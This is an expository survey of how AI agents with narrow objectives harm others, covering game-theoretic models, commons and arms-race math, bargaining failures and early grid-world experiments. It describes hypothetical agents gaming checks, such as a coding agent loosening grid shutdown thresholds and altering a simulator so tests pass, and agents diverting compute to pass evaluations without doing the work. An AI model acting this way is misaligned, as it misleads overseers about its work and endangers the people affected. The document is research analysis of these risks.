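# Risks from AI agents that pursue their own objective without regard to others' welfare

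## What the concern is and the concepts it uses

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective. Developers and users often give agents a narrow objective, one that counts only the agent's own result (reward, profit, a finished task) and gives no weight to effects on others. Suppose two rival delivery firms use AI agents to direct electric vans that work the same street and share a few charging points. Each firm scores its agent only on the parcels that agent delivers. An agent can then improve its score by leaving a van plugged in after it has enough charge, because the next van in its fleet may want the spot and the rival's need for it doesn't affect the score. It can also improve its score by parking a van across the pavement whenever that saves a minute.

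One concern is that agents with narrow objectives will come into conflict over whatever they share, which in this example is the chargers. Another is that they will enter arms races, in which each spends more to stay ahead but neither succeeds. For example, one firm sends vans early to hold a charger, the other sends them earlier still, and both deliver fewer parcels. A third is that they will harm bystanders, people who are neither the agent's user nor its rivals, such as the wheelchair user who finds the pavement blocked.

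It isn't obvious whether each of these gets worse as agents become more capable, that is, better at achieving their objectives. A more capable routing agent might find cleverer ways to hog the chargers, or it might work out that taking turns delivers more parcels over a month. Experimenters also measure capability differently (by the size of a network, how far ahead an agent plans, the generation of a model, or how much it reasons before acting), so a trend on one measure may not hold on another.

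### Rewards, games and equilibria

Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn more reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. The agent's rule for acting is called a policy, which *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) defines as giving the probability of each action in each state of the world. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting slightly less.

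When several agents act in the same world, the setting is a Markov game. At each step, every agent observes part of the world's state (such as where the vans are and which chargers are free) and picks an action. The state and the actions together determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward each agent gets. In a zero-sum game such as chess, one player's gain is always the other's loss. The delivery street is a general-sum game, where interests partly conflict and partly coincide. The fleets compete for chargers, but a collision that closes the road harms them both.

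A simple way to train agents in a Markov game is as independent learners, each of which learns from its own reward and treats the others as part of the environment. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained agents this way in an apple-gathering game. They describe the approach as a kind of bounded rationality because no agent reasons about how the other is learning. An independent learner on the delivery street would have no way to work out that its own hogging is training its rival to hog.

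A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Self-interested players may well settle at one, but the definition doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In a social dilemma, an equilibrium can be worse for every player than an outcome they could have reached together.

To see how, reduce the street to two agents and one choice. An agent can cooperate (leave the charger when the van has enough) or defect (stay). Four payoffs describe the game: R, the reward to each when both cooperate; P, the punishment to each when both defect; T, the temptation payoff to an agent that defects against a cooperator; and S, the "sucker" payoff to the cooperator in that case. Leibo and colleagues count the game as a social dilemma when these inequalities hold:

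- R > P, so mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- R > S, so mutual cooperation beats cooperating with a defector.
- 2R > T + S, so mutual cooperation beats an even chance of being the exploiter or the exploited.
- Either T > R, which is greed, or P > S, which is fear, or both.

The prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1 meets the conditions, since 3 > 1, 3 > 0 and 6 > 4. Both motives to defect are present, since 4 > 3 and 1 > 0. Whatever the other agent does, defecting earns one point more. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and it leaves each agent with 1 when both could have had 3 by cooperating.

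Baumann measures greed as T − R and fear as P − S. These terms refer to payoff differences and don't imply emotion, as *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a study of cooperation among organisations, states explicitly. Two other standard games each have only one of these motives.

| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
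| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

In Chicken, defecting is the better choice only against an agent that gives way. In Stag Hunt, cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator, so the only reason to defect is doubt about what the other agent will do. Credible assurance that the other agent will cooperate is therefore enough in Stag Hunt, but in Chicken it makes defection more attractive. Fear largely drives the arms race in Baumann's example. Nations may prefer to live in peace, but each worries about its neighbour and arms itself, so an arms race can start even when neither side wants an advantage over the other.

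### Indifference and hostility

An agent with a narrow objective is indifferent to others, which is different from being hostile to them. *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (2024) formalises this distinction. Each player minimises cos θ times its own cost plus sin θ times its opponent's, so the angle θ sets how it weighs the two. A player at θ = 0 is selfish and ignores its opponent's cost, while a player at θ = −90° ignores its own cost and acts only to make its opponent's as large as possible. At angles in between, a player will accept a higher cost for itself in order to raise its opponent's.

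The Stag Hunt payoffs show how this changes behaviour. Suppose an agent adds w times the other's payoff to its own. If the other is certain to cooperate, cooperating is worth 4 + 4w and defecting is worth 3, since the other then gets nothing. An indifferent agent (w = 0) therefore cooperates, because 4 is more than 3. An agent with w below −1/4 defects even when it is sure the other will cooperate. The same calculation is more hopeful for the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating is the better choice whatever the other agent does once w exceeds 1/3.

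Most of the worry about AI agents concerns indifference. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in its quickest path, the robot will probably knock it over. They argue that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly expresses indifference to the rest, and that the agent may cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage on its task. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) contains a theorem about what happens to the attributes an objective leaves out. In a more extreme thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot goes out for coffee and kills the people standing between it and the counter.

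*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) represents indifference in the agent's reward function. The function has two "caring coefficients", one weighting the agent's own reward and the other weighting the returns that others can expect after it has finished. Setting these to 1 and 0 gives the ordinary reinforcement learner, which the paper describes as oblivious to its impact. In one example, similar to the charging point, an agent takes a tool from a shared shed and carries it for the whole shift, long after it has stopped needing it, because returning the tool adds nothing to the agent's reward.

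Economists call the harm to the other workers in that example an externality, which is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than the one who chose it. Amodei and colleagues treat side effects as a stand-in for negative externalities, which are the real concern, since nobody needs to prevent a side effect that everyone likes. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) lists costs that one firm's agents impose on other firms among the economic problems of misaligned AI. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, cite a case where this has already happened. Automated crawlers competed to download training data for language models from small code-hosting sites, and the volume of their requests accidentally knocked some of the sites offline.

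### Where a narrow objective comes from

An agent can acquire a narrow objective in three ways, and evidence about one of them does not automatically transfer to the others.

Developers can train an agent to disregard others' welfare. If the reward depends only on the agent's own result, it gives the agent no incentive to avoid harming others, and a user cannot simply ask the trained agent to behave differently. Most grid-world experiments are of this kind, and they show what behavior a given reward produces in a learner with no prior training.

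A user can also state the objective in a prompt. Willis and colleagues asked language models to write strategies for three social dilemmas. In half the cases they described the desired attitude with words such as "selfish" or "opportunistic", and in the other half with words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial". An instruction like this is easy to change, but the model that receives it already has dispositions from its training. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, define one such disposition, "welfare regard", as considering how one's actions might benefit or harm others for their own sake. They gave language models computing jobs to finish on a shared queue, then introduced a second agent that could not run anything. Some models gave up places in the queue, though nothing in the task rewarded it, and models differed in how readily they did so. So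 a model with a task to finish may not be completely indifferent to others' welfare. Cassel and colleagues note that they measured apparent regard, and that the motive could be something else, such as a view that sharing serves some larger goal.

The remaining source is competitive selection, in which the agents that earn most get copied and the rest disappear. A narrow objective can arise this way without anyone training for it or requesting it. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up populations of twenty agents that answered arithmetic problems. All ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency, received 100 for any answer, right or wrong, and paid 1 for each token (roughly, a word fragment)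 it wrote. The experimenters replaced bankrupt agents with new ones, whose prompts were reworded copies of prompts from the five most profitable survivors.

The agents never learned the payment rule, got no feedback and had no memory. Even so, over 25 rounds their average output fell from 309 tokens to 160, and their accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. The market neither rewarded nor penalized accuracy, which fell because agents that wrote less working also made more mistakes. In a second market, where tokens were free and a wrong answer cost 500, accuracy rose to 94%. In a third version, which removed agents at random, accuracy if anything drifted upwards, so the rewording of prompts does not explain the fall in accuracy in the first market.

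Willis and colleagues simulated a milder form of selection, in which users imitate other users whose AI assistants earn more. In larger groups, the population became mostly selfish and worse off overall.

There is a serious argument that selection will work in the other direction. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), natural selection made organisms selfish because they had to compete for resources, whereas people select AI systems for being useful, which favours submissive and even sycophantic systems. The 94% market fits this view, since payment there followed what a customer would want. But a system can be useful to its user and totally indifferent to everyone else. A routing agent that holds a charger all afternoon to please its firm is entirely submissive, yet it still strands the rival's vans. The argument also assumes that whoever pays can tell useful work from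 cheap work and pays accordingly, which was not the case in the token market. However, Pilgrim and colleagues chose that market's payment rule themselves, and it produced carelessness rather than aggression.

Selection could in principle go further and produce hostility. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that when developers pick agents by how well they perform relative to others, one agent's loss becomes another's gain. They suggest that traits such as aggression, deception and vengefulness could then spread, as they plausibly did in human evolution.

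### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of groups of agents by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is a failure among agents that share a goal. In a simulated demonstration, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, now an old language model, on the American convention of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on an Indian convention of pulling to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Because both copies had the same aim, narrow objectives did not cause these failures.

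They define conflict as any outcome of a general-sum game that is off the Pareto frontier, meaning that some other outcome would leave at least one agent better off and none worse off. This includes wars, lawsuits and arms races, but also an overfished lake. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma qualifies because the agents got 1 each when they could have got 3 each. Two vans that both overstay at their chargers are also in conflict under this definition, even if they never come near each other.

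Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, typically secret and at the expense of a third party. The classic example is firms that jointly keep prices high when they should compete.

This scheme has no separate category for harm to bystanders. Hammond and colleagues leave out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system, and a lone delivery agent can block a pavement. The scheme covers bystanders when agents collude against them, or when competition between agents makes each one more reckless than it would be alone. The Pareto test can also miss harm to bystanders if it counts only the agents' payoffs. Suppose the two firms agree on an efficient split of the chargers and both keep parking in the cycle lane. The cyclists are no safer than before, but there is no conflict under the test because neither firm can do better without making the other worse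 off.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They think conflict and collusion may get worse, because those problems come from the systems' objectives, which greater capability does not correct. They also allow that capable systems could help settle conflicts by searching through more possible deals, monitoring agreements or acting as mediators. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced the survey in February 2025, acknowledged that most of the dynamics it described had not yet emerged.

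## The theoretical case that self-interested optimisation harms others

Much of the theory consists of models small enough to solve on paper. They show what has to be true for an agent to hurt someone else by pursuing its own objective, and whether the damage grows as the agent becomes more capable. They cannot show how often agents will cause harm in practice.

### What happens to whatever an objective leaves out

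Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a robot working for a person whose interests its objective only partly covers. They describe the world as a list of attributes, such as a website's ad revenue and the well-being of its community. The person cares about all the attributes, but the objective mentions only some of them. The model assumes that:

- The person's utility is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises.
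- The robot's objective is continuous, rises with every attribute it mentions and ignores the rest.
- All attributes draw on the same limited resources, so once those run out, one attribute can rise only if another falls.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The robot keeps changing the world until its objective is as high as the resources allow.

If the world settles into a final state under these assumptions, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that is in the objective. This would increase the objective, so the state would not be final.

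The person's gains might outweigh these losses, but a further theorem gives conditions under which they don't. The main condition is compactness, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or undesirable. If it holds, and some attribute missing from the objective can fall far enough, the person's utility eventually drops below any given level. The paper's example is a recommender system scored on ad revenue and engagement quality but not on content diversity or community well-being. Overall utility rises at first and then falls, so a short trial would look like a success.

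In the original model, the missing attributes are all things the robot's own principal cares about. The result extends to bystanders if "utility" counts everyone's welfare. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* allows for this reading by letting one attribute stand for one person's well-being and another for someone else's. But the result then depends heavily on the assumption about shared resources. The theorem applies to pedestrians' access to the pavement, because a delivery agent can turn pavement space into parcels delivered. It gives no reason to expect slower broadband for residents, because the agent can't turn broadband speed into parcels. More capable agents can probably make use of more things, so the theorem would apply to more of other people's interests.

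Neth also thinks that compactness is the wrong condition. In one example, the user's well-being x and a bystander's well-being y (Neth's labels are happiness and beauty) are limited by 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and total welfare is x + y. An agent that counts only x pushes y down to 0 and x up to about 4.25. If both people started at 3, total welfare falls from 6 to 4.25. If both started at 2, it rises from 4 to 4.25, although the bystander still ends with nothing. Compactness holds in both cases. It also excludes any measure of welfare that has a floor, and an agent can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

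Neth replaces this with a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some attribute missing from the agent's objective is above its minimum today and any world in which it hits the minimum is worse than today's. Under this condition, the original theorem guarantees that optimisation eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing. For a bystander, Actual Balance means that no benefit to the user could make up for her losing everything the attribute covers. That is easy to accept when the attribute is her health or livelihood, but much less so when it is her choice of parking space. Neth's result also concerns only the long run, not how quickly things get worse.

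Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove that adding the bystander to the objective may not be enough if the objective gets the trade-offs wrong. In their example, a restaurant agent values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Depending on the weights, its best plan may be to buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely. More generally, an objective that includes every attribute can still lead to any point on the Pareto frontier, including the one people like least. The proof shows that bad objectives exist, but Cross and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't show how likely training is to produce one.

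Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two other fixes. The robot could hold constant every attribute missing from its objective, which is hard when nobody has a full list of them. Or the person could revise the objective at regular intervals, before the robot has changed the world too much. These revisions protect a bystander only if the person notices the bystander's losses and cares about them.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies agents with a fixed objective that scores outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. Under the paper's conditions, random behaviour is safe because it achieves so little, but an agent that is sufficiently capable of optimising its objective causes a catastrophe unless its designers supplied an impractically large amount of information about what they value. In one example, a coding agent runs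 an energy grid and is scored on having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. A clumsy agent would struggle to get a single code change accepted, but a very capable one could loosen the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass.

They also prove that an agent with limited capability can do better than no agent, even with a poor objective, provided the limit is set correctly. So in their model, some capability helps but too much is disastrous. The main weakness is the assumption that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but information still doesn't carry over between groups. People's preferences are much more regular than that, so an agent that had learned the regularities would need less instruction than the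 theorem implies.

### How harm grows with capability

A simpler model shows the dependence on capability more clearly. An agent chooses an amount a of some activity, such as the number of van trips in a day. The activity earns the agent ka and costs it a²/2, where k is the agent's capability. The agent maximises its net gain, ka − a²/2, by choosing a = k, which gives a net gain of k²/2.

If each unit of activity does the same harm h to a bystander, total harm is ha. The agent ignores this harm and still chooses a = k, so total harm is hk, which grows in proportion to capability. Someone who counted both parties would maximise ka − a²/2 − ha and choose a = k − h (assuming k is at least h). The agent therefore does h units too much, however capable it is. Total welfare is (k − h)²/2 at the better choice and k²/2 − hk at the agent's choice. The difference is h²/2, which doesn't depend on k.

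If each extra unit does more harm than the one before, as when traffic builds up, we can write harm as ha²/2. The choice that maximises total welfare is now a = k/(1 + h), so the agent's excess grows with its capability. The loss in total welfare is k²h²/(2(1 + h)), which quadruples whenever k doubles. The table gives both cases for h = 1.

| Capability k | Agent's gain | Harm, constant per unit | Welfare loss | Harm, rising per unit | Welfare loss |
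|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 0.5 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 50 | 10 | 0.5 | 50 | 25 |

Even in this simple model, whether capability makes an indifferent agent more dangerous depends on whether the harm per unit is constant or rising. When it is constant, the most capable agent in the table creates a benefit five times as large as the harm. When it rises, that agent's benefit equals the harm, and if h were above 1, everyone taken together would be better off without the agent. In both cases, a more capable agent leaves the bystander worse off, because nothing in the model compensates her.

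The model also assumes an open-ended objective, where more is always better. Suppose instead that the agent has a fixed number of parcels to deliver and then stops. If capability means delivering more parcels per trip, a more capable agent makes fewer trips and does less harm. Whether greater capability increases harm therefore depends largely on whether the agent's task has an end.

### Prices, bargaining and liability

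A long-standing reply to arguments of this kind is that self-interest often serves other people very well. Bakers, for example, feed their customers to make a profit. In a competitive market, prices lead selfish buyers and sellers to an outcome on the Pareto frontier, provided nobody is big enough to set prices, people know what they are buying, and everything they care about has a price.

Harm to bystanders fails the last condition almost by definition. The wheelchair user doesn't sell the delivery firm the right to block the pavement, so the firm's costs don't reflect what she loses. If the city charged the firm h for each unit of activity in the constant-harm model, the firm's agent would choose a = k − h, the best level for everyone combined. An agent with a narrow objective can respond well to such a charge, but someone has to set the charge and include it in the agent's score.

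Market prices can also restrain agents that work against their own firm. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, the economist Gabor Pinter models AI agents that value both their firm's profit and a "proxy score". They can raise this score by diverting computing capacity to something useless, such as passing an evaluation without doing the work. When agents divert more capacity, firms hire less labour and wages fall. Each remaining unit of useful AI work then becomes more profitable, which gives agents a reason to divert less.

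This discipline weakens if diversion also raises the risk of a disaster that hits every firm. A disaster would destroy profits but not affect the proxy score, so a higher risk makes useful work less attractive and encourages more diversion. The same economy can then settle at either a low or a high level of diversion. Investors know that a disaster would cost them money, but ignore their own contribution to its probability. Pinter asked frontier language models for plausible parameter values, and their central estimates implied a single equilibrium with little diversion. This is only mildly reassuring because the estimates were guesses. The mechanism also requires agents to care somewhat about profit, since falling wages would have no effect on an agent that valued only its proxy score.

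Where there is no market, the affected parties might negotiate, an idea associated with the economist Ronald Coase. In the constant-harm case with k = 10 and h = 1, cutting activity from 10 to 9 costs the agent's owner 0.5 and saves the bystander 1, so any payment between 0.5 and 1 leaves both better off. But unless the law gives bystanders a right not to be harmed, they have to make that payment. They also have to know whose agent it is, reach someone who can change its instructions, and spend less than 0.5 on the negotiation. If the harm is spread over a thousand pedestrians, each would also prefer that the others paid. Personal AI agents might make negotiation cheap enough to be worthwhile, at least for people who have one.

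Liability reverses the payment, and an owner who must compensate the bystander in full has a reason to limit activity to k − h. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the difficulty of applying liability with an agent that automatically orders supplies. One bad order can affect a vendor, a competitor, a manufacturer and, if the item matters for safety, the workers who use it. None of them agreed to let the agent place orders. The harm may have several causes at once, including the vendor's web page, the model that followed it, the authority the firm gave the agent and a review schedule that let the error happen forty times before anyone looked. No liability rule can work without a record that links the decisions to the actions.

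The people or companies an agent harms sometimes can't identify its owner. *Who Owns This Agent* (2026) describes a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that sends another company millions of queries an hour, slowing that company's service for everyone else. The company can see the traffic but can't tell whose account is behind it.

In the activity model, if victims identify the owner only a fraction q of the time, the owner expects to pay qha and chooses a = k − qh, which leaves a welfare loss of (1 − q)²h²/2. Tracing half of all cases would remove three quarters of the loss, which suggests that even imperfect tracing is worthwhile. Courts could in principle remove the rest by awarding damages above the harm done, but this would not deter an owner who could not pay them.

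All of this assumes that owners can make their agents respond to the threat of a lawsuit. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal analysis, disputes this. It argues that holding principals accountable will not be enough, because agents already pursue unintended goals through decisions that nobody fully controls. The objection is stronger when an agent's objective comes from training than when it comes from instructions, since a firm that loses a case may be unable to retrain a model it rents from someone else.

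### Sharing a resource

When several self-interested agents draw on the same resource, they harm one another as well as bystanders. Economists call the typical result a tragedy of the commons, in which users together deplete or spoil something they all depend on.

Suppose n users share a resource, and each chooses how much to use, x. Each unit of use is worth 1 − X, where X is everyone's combined use, so each user earns x(1 − X). The group's total earnings, X(1 − X), are highest at X = 1/2, where they equal 1/4.

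A selfish user takes the others' use as given. Increasing its own use slightly earns it 1 − X per unit added but reduces its earnings on the x units it already uses by x per unit added, so it stops where 1 − X = x. This is true of every user, so each uses x = 1/(n + 1). Total use is n/(n + 1), and total earnings are n/(n + 1)², which is a fraction 4n/(n + 1)² of the best attainable total.

Two self-interested users of a shared resource earn 8/9 of the most they could earn together, so two delivery fleets that share a few chargers would lose only about a tenth of their potential earnings. Ten users earn about a third of the most they could, and a hundred earn 4%. The fraction falls because each user ignores the losses it causes the others, and the more users there are, the larger the share of those losses that falls on someone else.

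Every user in this model already optimises perfectly, so the damage depends on how many users there are, not on how clever they are. Capability can still matter indirectly, by making use cheaper. Suppose each unit of use costs the user c, and better technology lowers c. Each user then earns x(1 − c − X), and the same steps show that the group keeps the same fraction of the best total as before. Lowering c raises that total, so the absolute loss grows, and physical use, which is now n(1 − c)/(n + 1), rises too. Cheap agents may also increase n, because more people can afford to run one. The model also leaves out the effect of past use on the resource. A real fishery or water table can collapse when use gets too high, and the loss would then be much greater than these fractions suggest.

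One reply is that agents can do better when they meet repeatedly. As Baumann notes in a review of the literature, a player may forgo an immediate gain because it expects the other to retaliate later. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, suppose both players cooperate until either one defects, after which both defect for ever. A player who defects first gains 1 in that round but loses 2 in every later round. Cooperation is therefore stable if each player gives the next round at least a third as much weight as the current one.

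Cooperation is harder to sustain in the commons. Suppose the users agree to split equally the total use that maximises their combined earnings, and to return to selfish use permanently if anyone takes more. With two users, each agrees to use 1/4 and earns 0.125 a round. A user who cheats would use 3/8 and earn 0.141 once, then 0.111 in each later round. Cheating brings no overall gain if users weight each round at least 9/17 (about 0.53) as much as the one before it. For n users, the required weight is (n + 1)²/(n² + 6n + 1).

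| Users | Share of best total kept by selfish users | Weight on the next round needed to sustain the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 0.53 |
| 5 | 56% | 0.64 |
| 10 | 33% | 0.75 |
| 100 | 4% | 0.96 |

Cooperation is therefore hardest to sustain in the groups that need it most. The agreement also works only if users notice overuse, keep meeting the same users, and don't know which round will be the last. An agent that doesn't remember earlier rounds can't punish cheating, and a cheater that can return under a new name can escape punishment. If punishment is permanent, mistaking an accident for cheating ends cooperation for good. Baumann points out that more forgiving strategies avoid the long cycles of retaliation that can follow a single defection. Reputation can help when the same pair rarely meets again, but only if reputations are accurate and widely known.

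Greater capability should make cooperation easier to sustain in repeated interactions, because an agent that plans further ahead gives more weight to later rounds and one with better monitoring catches more cheating. But this does not protect bystanders. A pedestrian cannot retaliate against a routing agent, so repeated play gives the agent no reason to consider her. Repeated play can even harm third parties, since the threats that sustain cooperation between two firms can also sustain an agreement to exploit their customers.

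### Arms races

The standard model of an arms race is the Tullock contest, in which n contestants compete for a prize worth V. Each chooses an effort e, which costs c per unit, and wins with probability eʳ divided by the sum of everyone's eʳ. The exponent r measures how decisive effort is. In a contest between two, a contestant who puts in twice its rival's effort wins with probability 2/3 if r = 1 and 4/5 if r = 2.

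If all contestants are alike and choose the same effort e, each one's chance of winning rises with its own effort at a rate of r(n − 1)/(n²e). Each adds effort until this rate times V equals c. Each contestant therefore spends ce = r(n − 1)V/n², and total spending is r(n − 1)V/n.

For a prize of 100 and r = 1, two contestants spend 25 each. Their chances are even, so each nets 25 on average, when each could have had 50 if neither had spent anything. With ten contestants, total spending reaches 90. With two contestants and r = 2, total spending equals the prize.

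The formula holds only while r is at most n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two contestants. Above that, each would spend more than its expected winnings and would do better by staying out. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) proves that if r is above 2 for everyone, there is no equilibrium in which each contestant picks a definite level of effort, so contestants have to randomise. Expected spending still cannot exceed the value of the prize, because any contestant can guarantee itself a payoff of zero by making no effort.

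The unit cost c doesn't appear in the formula for spending. If better technology halves the cost of effort for everyone, each contestant makes twice as much effort and spends the same as before, so the contestants gain nothing. A bystander who suffers in proportion to the physical effort, such as someone living beside a road where two fleets race for chargers, suffers twice as much. Of these models, this is the one in which an increase in every agent's capability most clearly harms others.

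By contrast, total spending falls when one of two equal contestants gains a cost advantage. The equilibrium condition in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (2026) implies that two contestants spend the same amount even when their unit costs differ, and that each spends rV times the product of their chances of winning. This product is largest when the chances are even. Suppose r = 1, the prize V is 100, and one side's unit cost falls to a third of the other's. Its chance of winning rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and total spending falls from 50 to 37.5. Total physical effort still rises by half, because the leader gets more effort for its money.

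*Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (2026) shows that a shared signal or recommendation cannot always get the contestants in a single contest to ease off. If there is an equilibrium in which each contestant picks a definite level of effort and would do strictly worse with any other, at least one of them would gain by ignoring any signal or recommendation that they all make less effort. Contestants may be able to ease off if the contest is repeated, for the reasons that apply to the commons, or if they can sign an enforceable agreement.

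The model also counts all effort as waste, although effort can benefit others. Two delivery firms competing for customers may offer faster service and lower prices, and two laboratories racing for a patent may produce a medicine sooner. Whether a race among AI agents harms others therefore depends on what the agents do to compete, which the model does not specify.

### Why selfish agents would fight

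The contest model doesn't explain why agents would fight when they could both do better by settling. Suppose two agents fight over something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning, and each loses 10 by fighting. Fighting is then worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each on average, so both would be better off with any split that gives each of them more than 40.

The political scientist James Fearon asked this about states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He objects that most accounts of war explain why fighting might look attractive, but not why the parties fail to find a deal that both would prefer. Such a deal exists under fairly weak conditions: the prize must be divisible, and the parties must not enjoy gambling. If A wins with probability p, and the costs of fighting are c_A and c_B as fractions of the prize, both sides prefer any division that gives A a share between p − c_A and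 p + c_B to fighting. In the example above, that is anything from 40 to 60.

The states in Fearon's account of war are as selfish as any agent with a narrow objective, and their selfishness makes them want to settle. Selfishness alone therefore doesn't explain why they fight. Fearon gives three possible explanations: private information, indivisible stakes and an inability to commit.

Each side may know things about its own strength or resolve that the other doesn't, and this private information can prevent a deal. If each agent in the example puts its own chance of winning above 60%, each expects more than 50 from fighting, so no split of 100 can satisfy both. They could share what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, or to hide it to keep the advantage of surprise. Fearon discusses the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, before which many Russians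 held the Japanese army in contempt, partly because of the army's deliberate secrecy, according to one historian he cites. Britain, as a recent ally of Japan, had a better idea of the army's strength.

Greater capability should ease part of this problem. Better reasoning would resolve some disagreements in which the parties draw different conclusions from the same facts. Software agents could also show each other their code or logs, if their owners allowed it. But more capable agents would still have an incentive to bluff, and their bluffs may be harder to detect. Capability could also reduce the losses from fighting, which would leave less room for agreement. Suppose two agents with even odds of winning are dividing 100 units. If each would lose 1 unit by fighting instead of 10, the splits both would accept narrow from 40–60 units each to 49–51. The agents will then fight if both put their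 own chances of winning above 51%.

Agents may fight over a prize that they cannot divide, such as the choice of a king. Fearon finds this explanation unpersuasive because the parties can usually make side payments, link the dispute to another issue or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, goes further and argues that indivisibility is never the real obstacle. Tossing a coin for the prize is worth 50 to each agent, while fighting is worth only 40. But the loser of the toss has nothing and could still get an expected 40 by fighting, so the toss works only if both agents can bind themselves to accept the result.

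The last of the three, the inability to commit, looks like the most serious for AI. Suppose A and B contest a resource that will yield 100 this year and 300 over all later years. The winner of a fight takes everything, and each side loses 10 by fighting. The two are equally likely to win today, but next year B will win nine times in ten. If A fights now, it expects half of 400, minus 10, which is 190. If it waits, it can get at most 100 this year. After that, B could expect 270 − 10 = 260 from fighting, so it will never leave A more than 40 of the remaining 300. Waiting is therefore worth at most 140 to A, so A attacks. Both would have preferred to split the 400 equally, but B can't credibly promise today that it will still share once it is strong.

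Powell shows that the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, underlies preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and disputes over assets that affect future strength. He adds that a lack of information cannot explain very long wars, since after a few years each side knows the other well. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's account to states competing over AI and concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. The argument also applies to AI agents, since an upgrade could suddenly change their relative strength, and faster progress makes this worse. However, agents might be able to make binding promises that states cannot, for instance by handing the disputed asset to a program that enforces the agreement. This would work only if neither agent could later take control of the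 program, which is harder to guarantee as agents become more capable.

Arms races can also lead to war. Powell describes cases where neither side expects its position to weaken, but one may still attack because the cost of deterring the other year after year is higher than the expected cost of eliminating the threat by force.

Fearon sets aside another explanation for war that he considers very important in practice, which is that the leaders who order wars don't bear the losses. An agent with a narrow objective could easily be in this position. Suppose a fight causes each side losses of 10, of which 8 fall on people its agent's objective ignores, such as users who lose service or residents near the disputed chargers. Each agent then counts losses of only 2. The range of splits that both would accept narrows from 40–60 to 48–52, and the agents will fight if each puts its own chance of winning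 above 52%.

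## Reinforcement learners competing in grid worlds

Models solved on paper usually assume that agents already know their best strategy. In the late 2010s, researchers began to let self-interested agents learn strategies by trial and error in grid worlds, simple video games played on a board of squares. The agents started by acting at random and earned reward only for their own results, so any fighting between them had to be learned. The experiments are old and their agents were tiny, but they introduced games that researchers still use, and they include a direct test of whether greater capability makes such agents more aggressive.

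### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues built two games for two learners. In Gathering, the players collect apples, which are worth 1 point each and grow back after a set delay. A player can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a set time. Hitting the rival earns no points, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself until the rival returns.

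In Wolfpack, the players are two wolves chasing prey. When one touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is higher if both are there. The idea is that two wolves can defend a carcass from scavengers. Hunting together counts as cooperating, and hunting alone counts as defecting.

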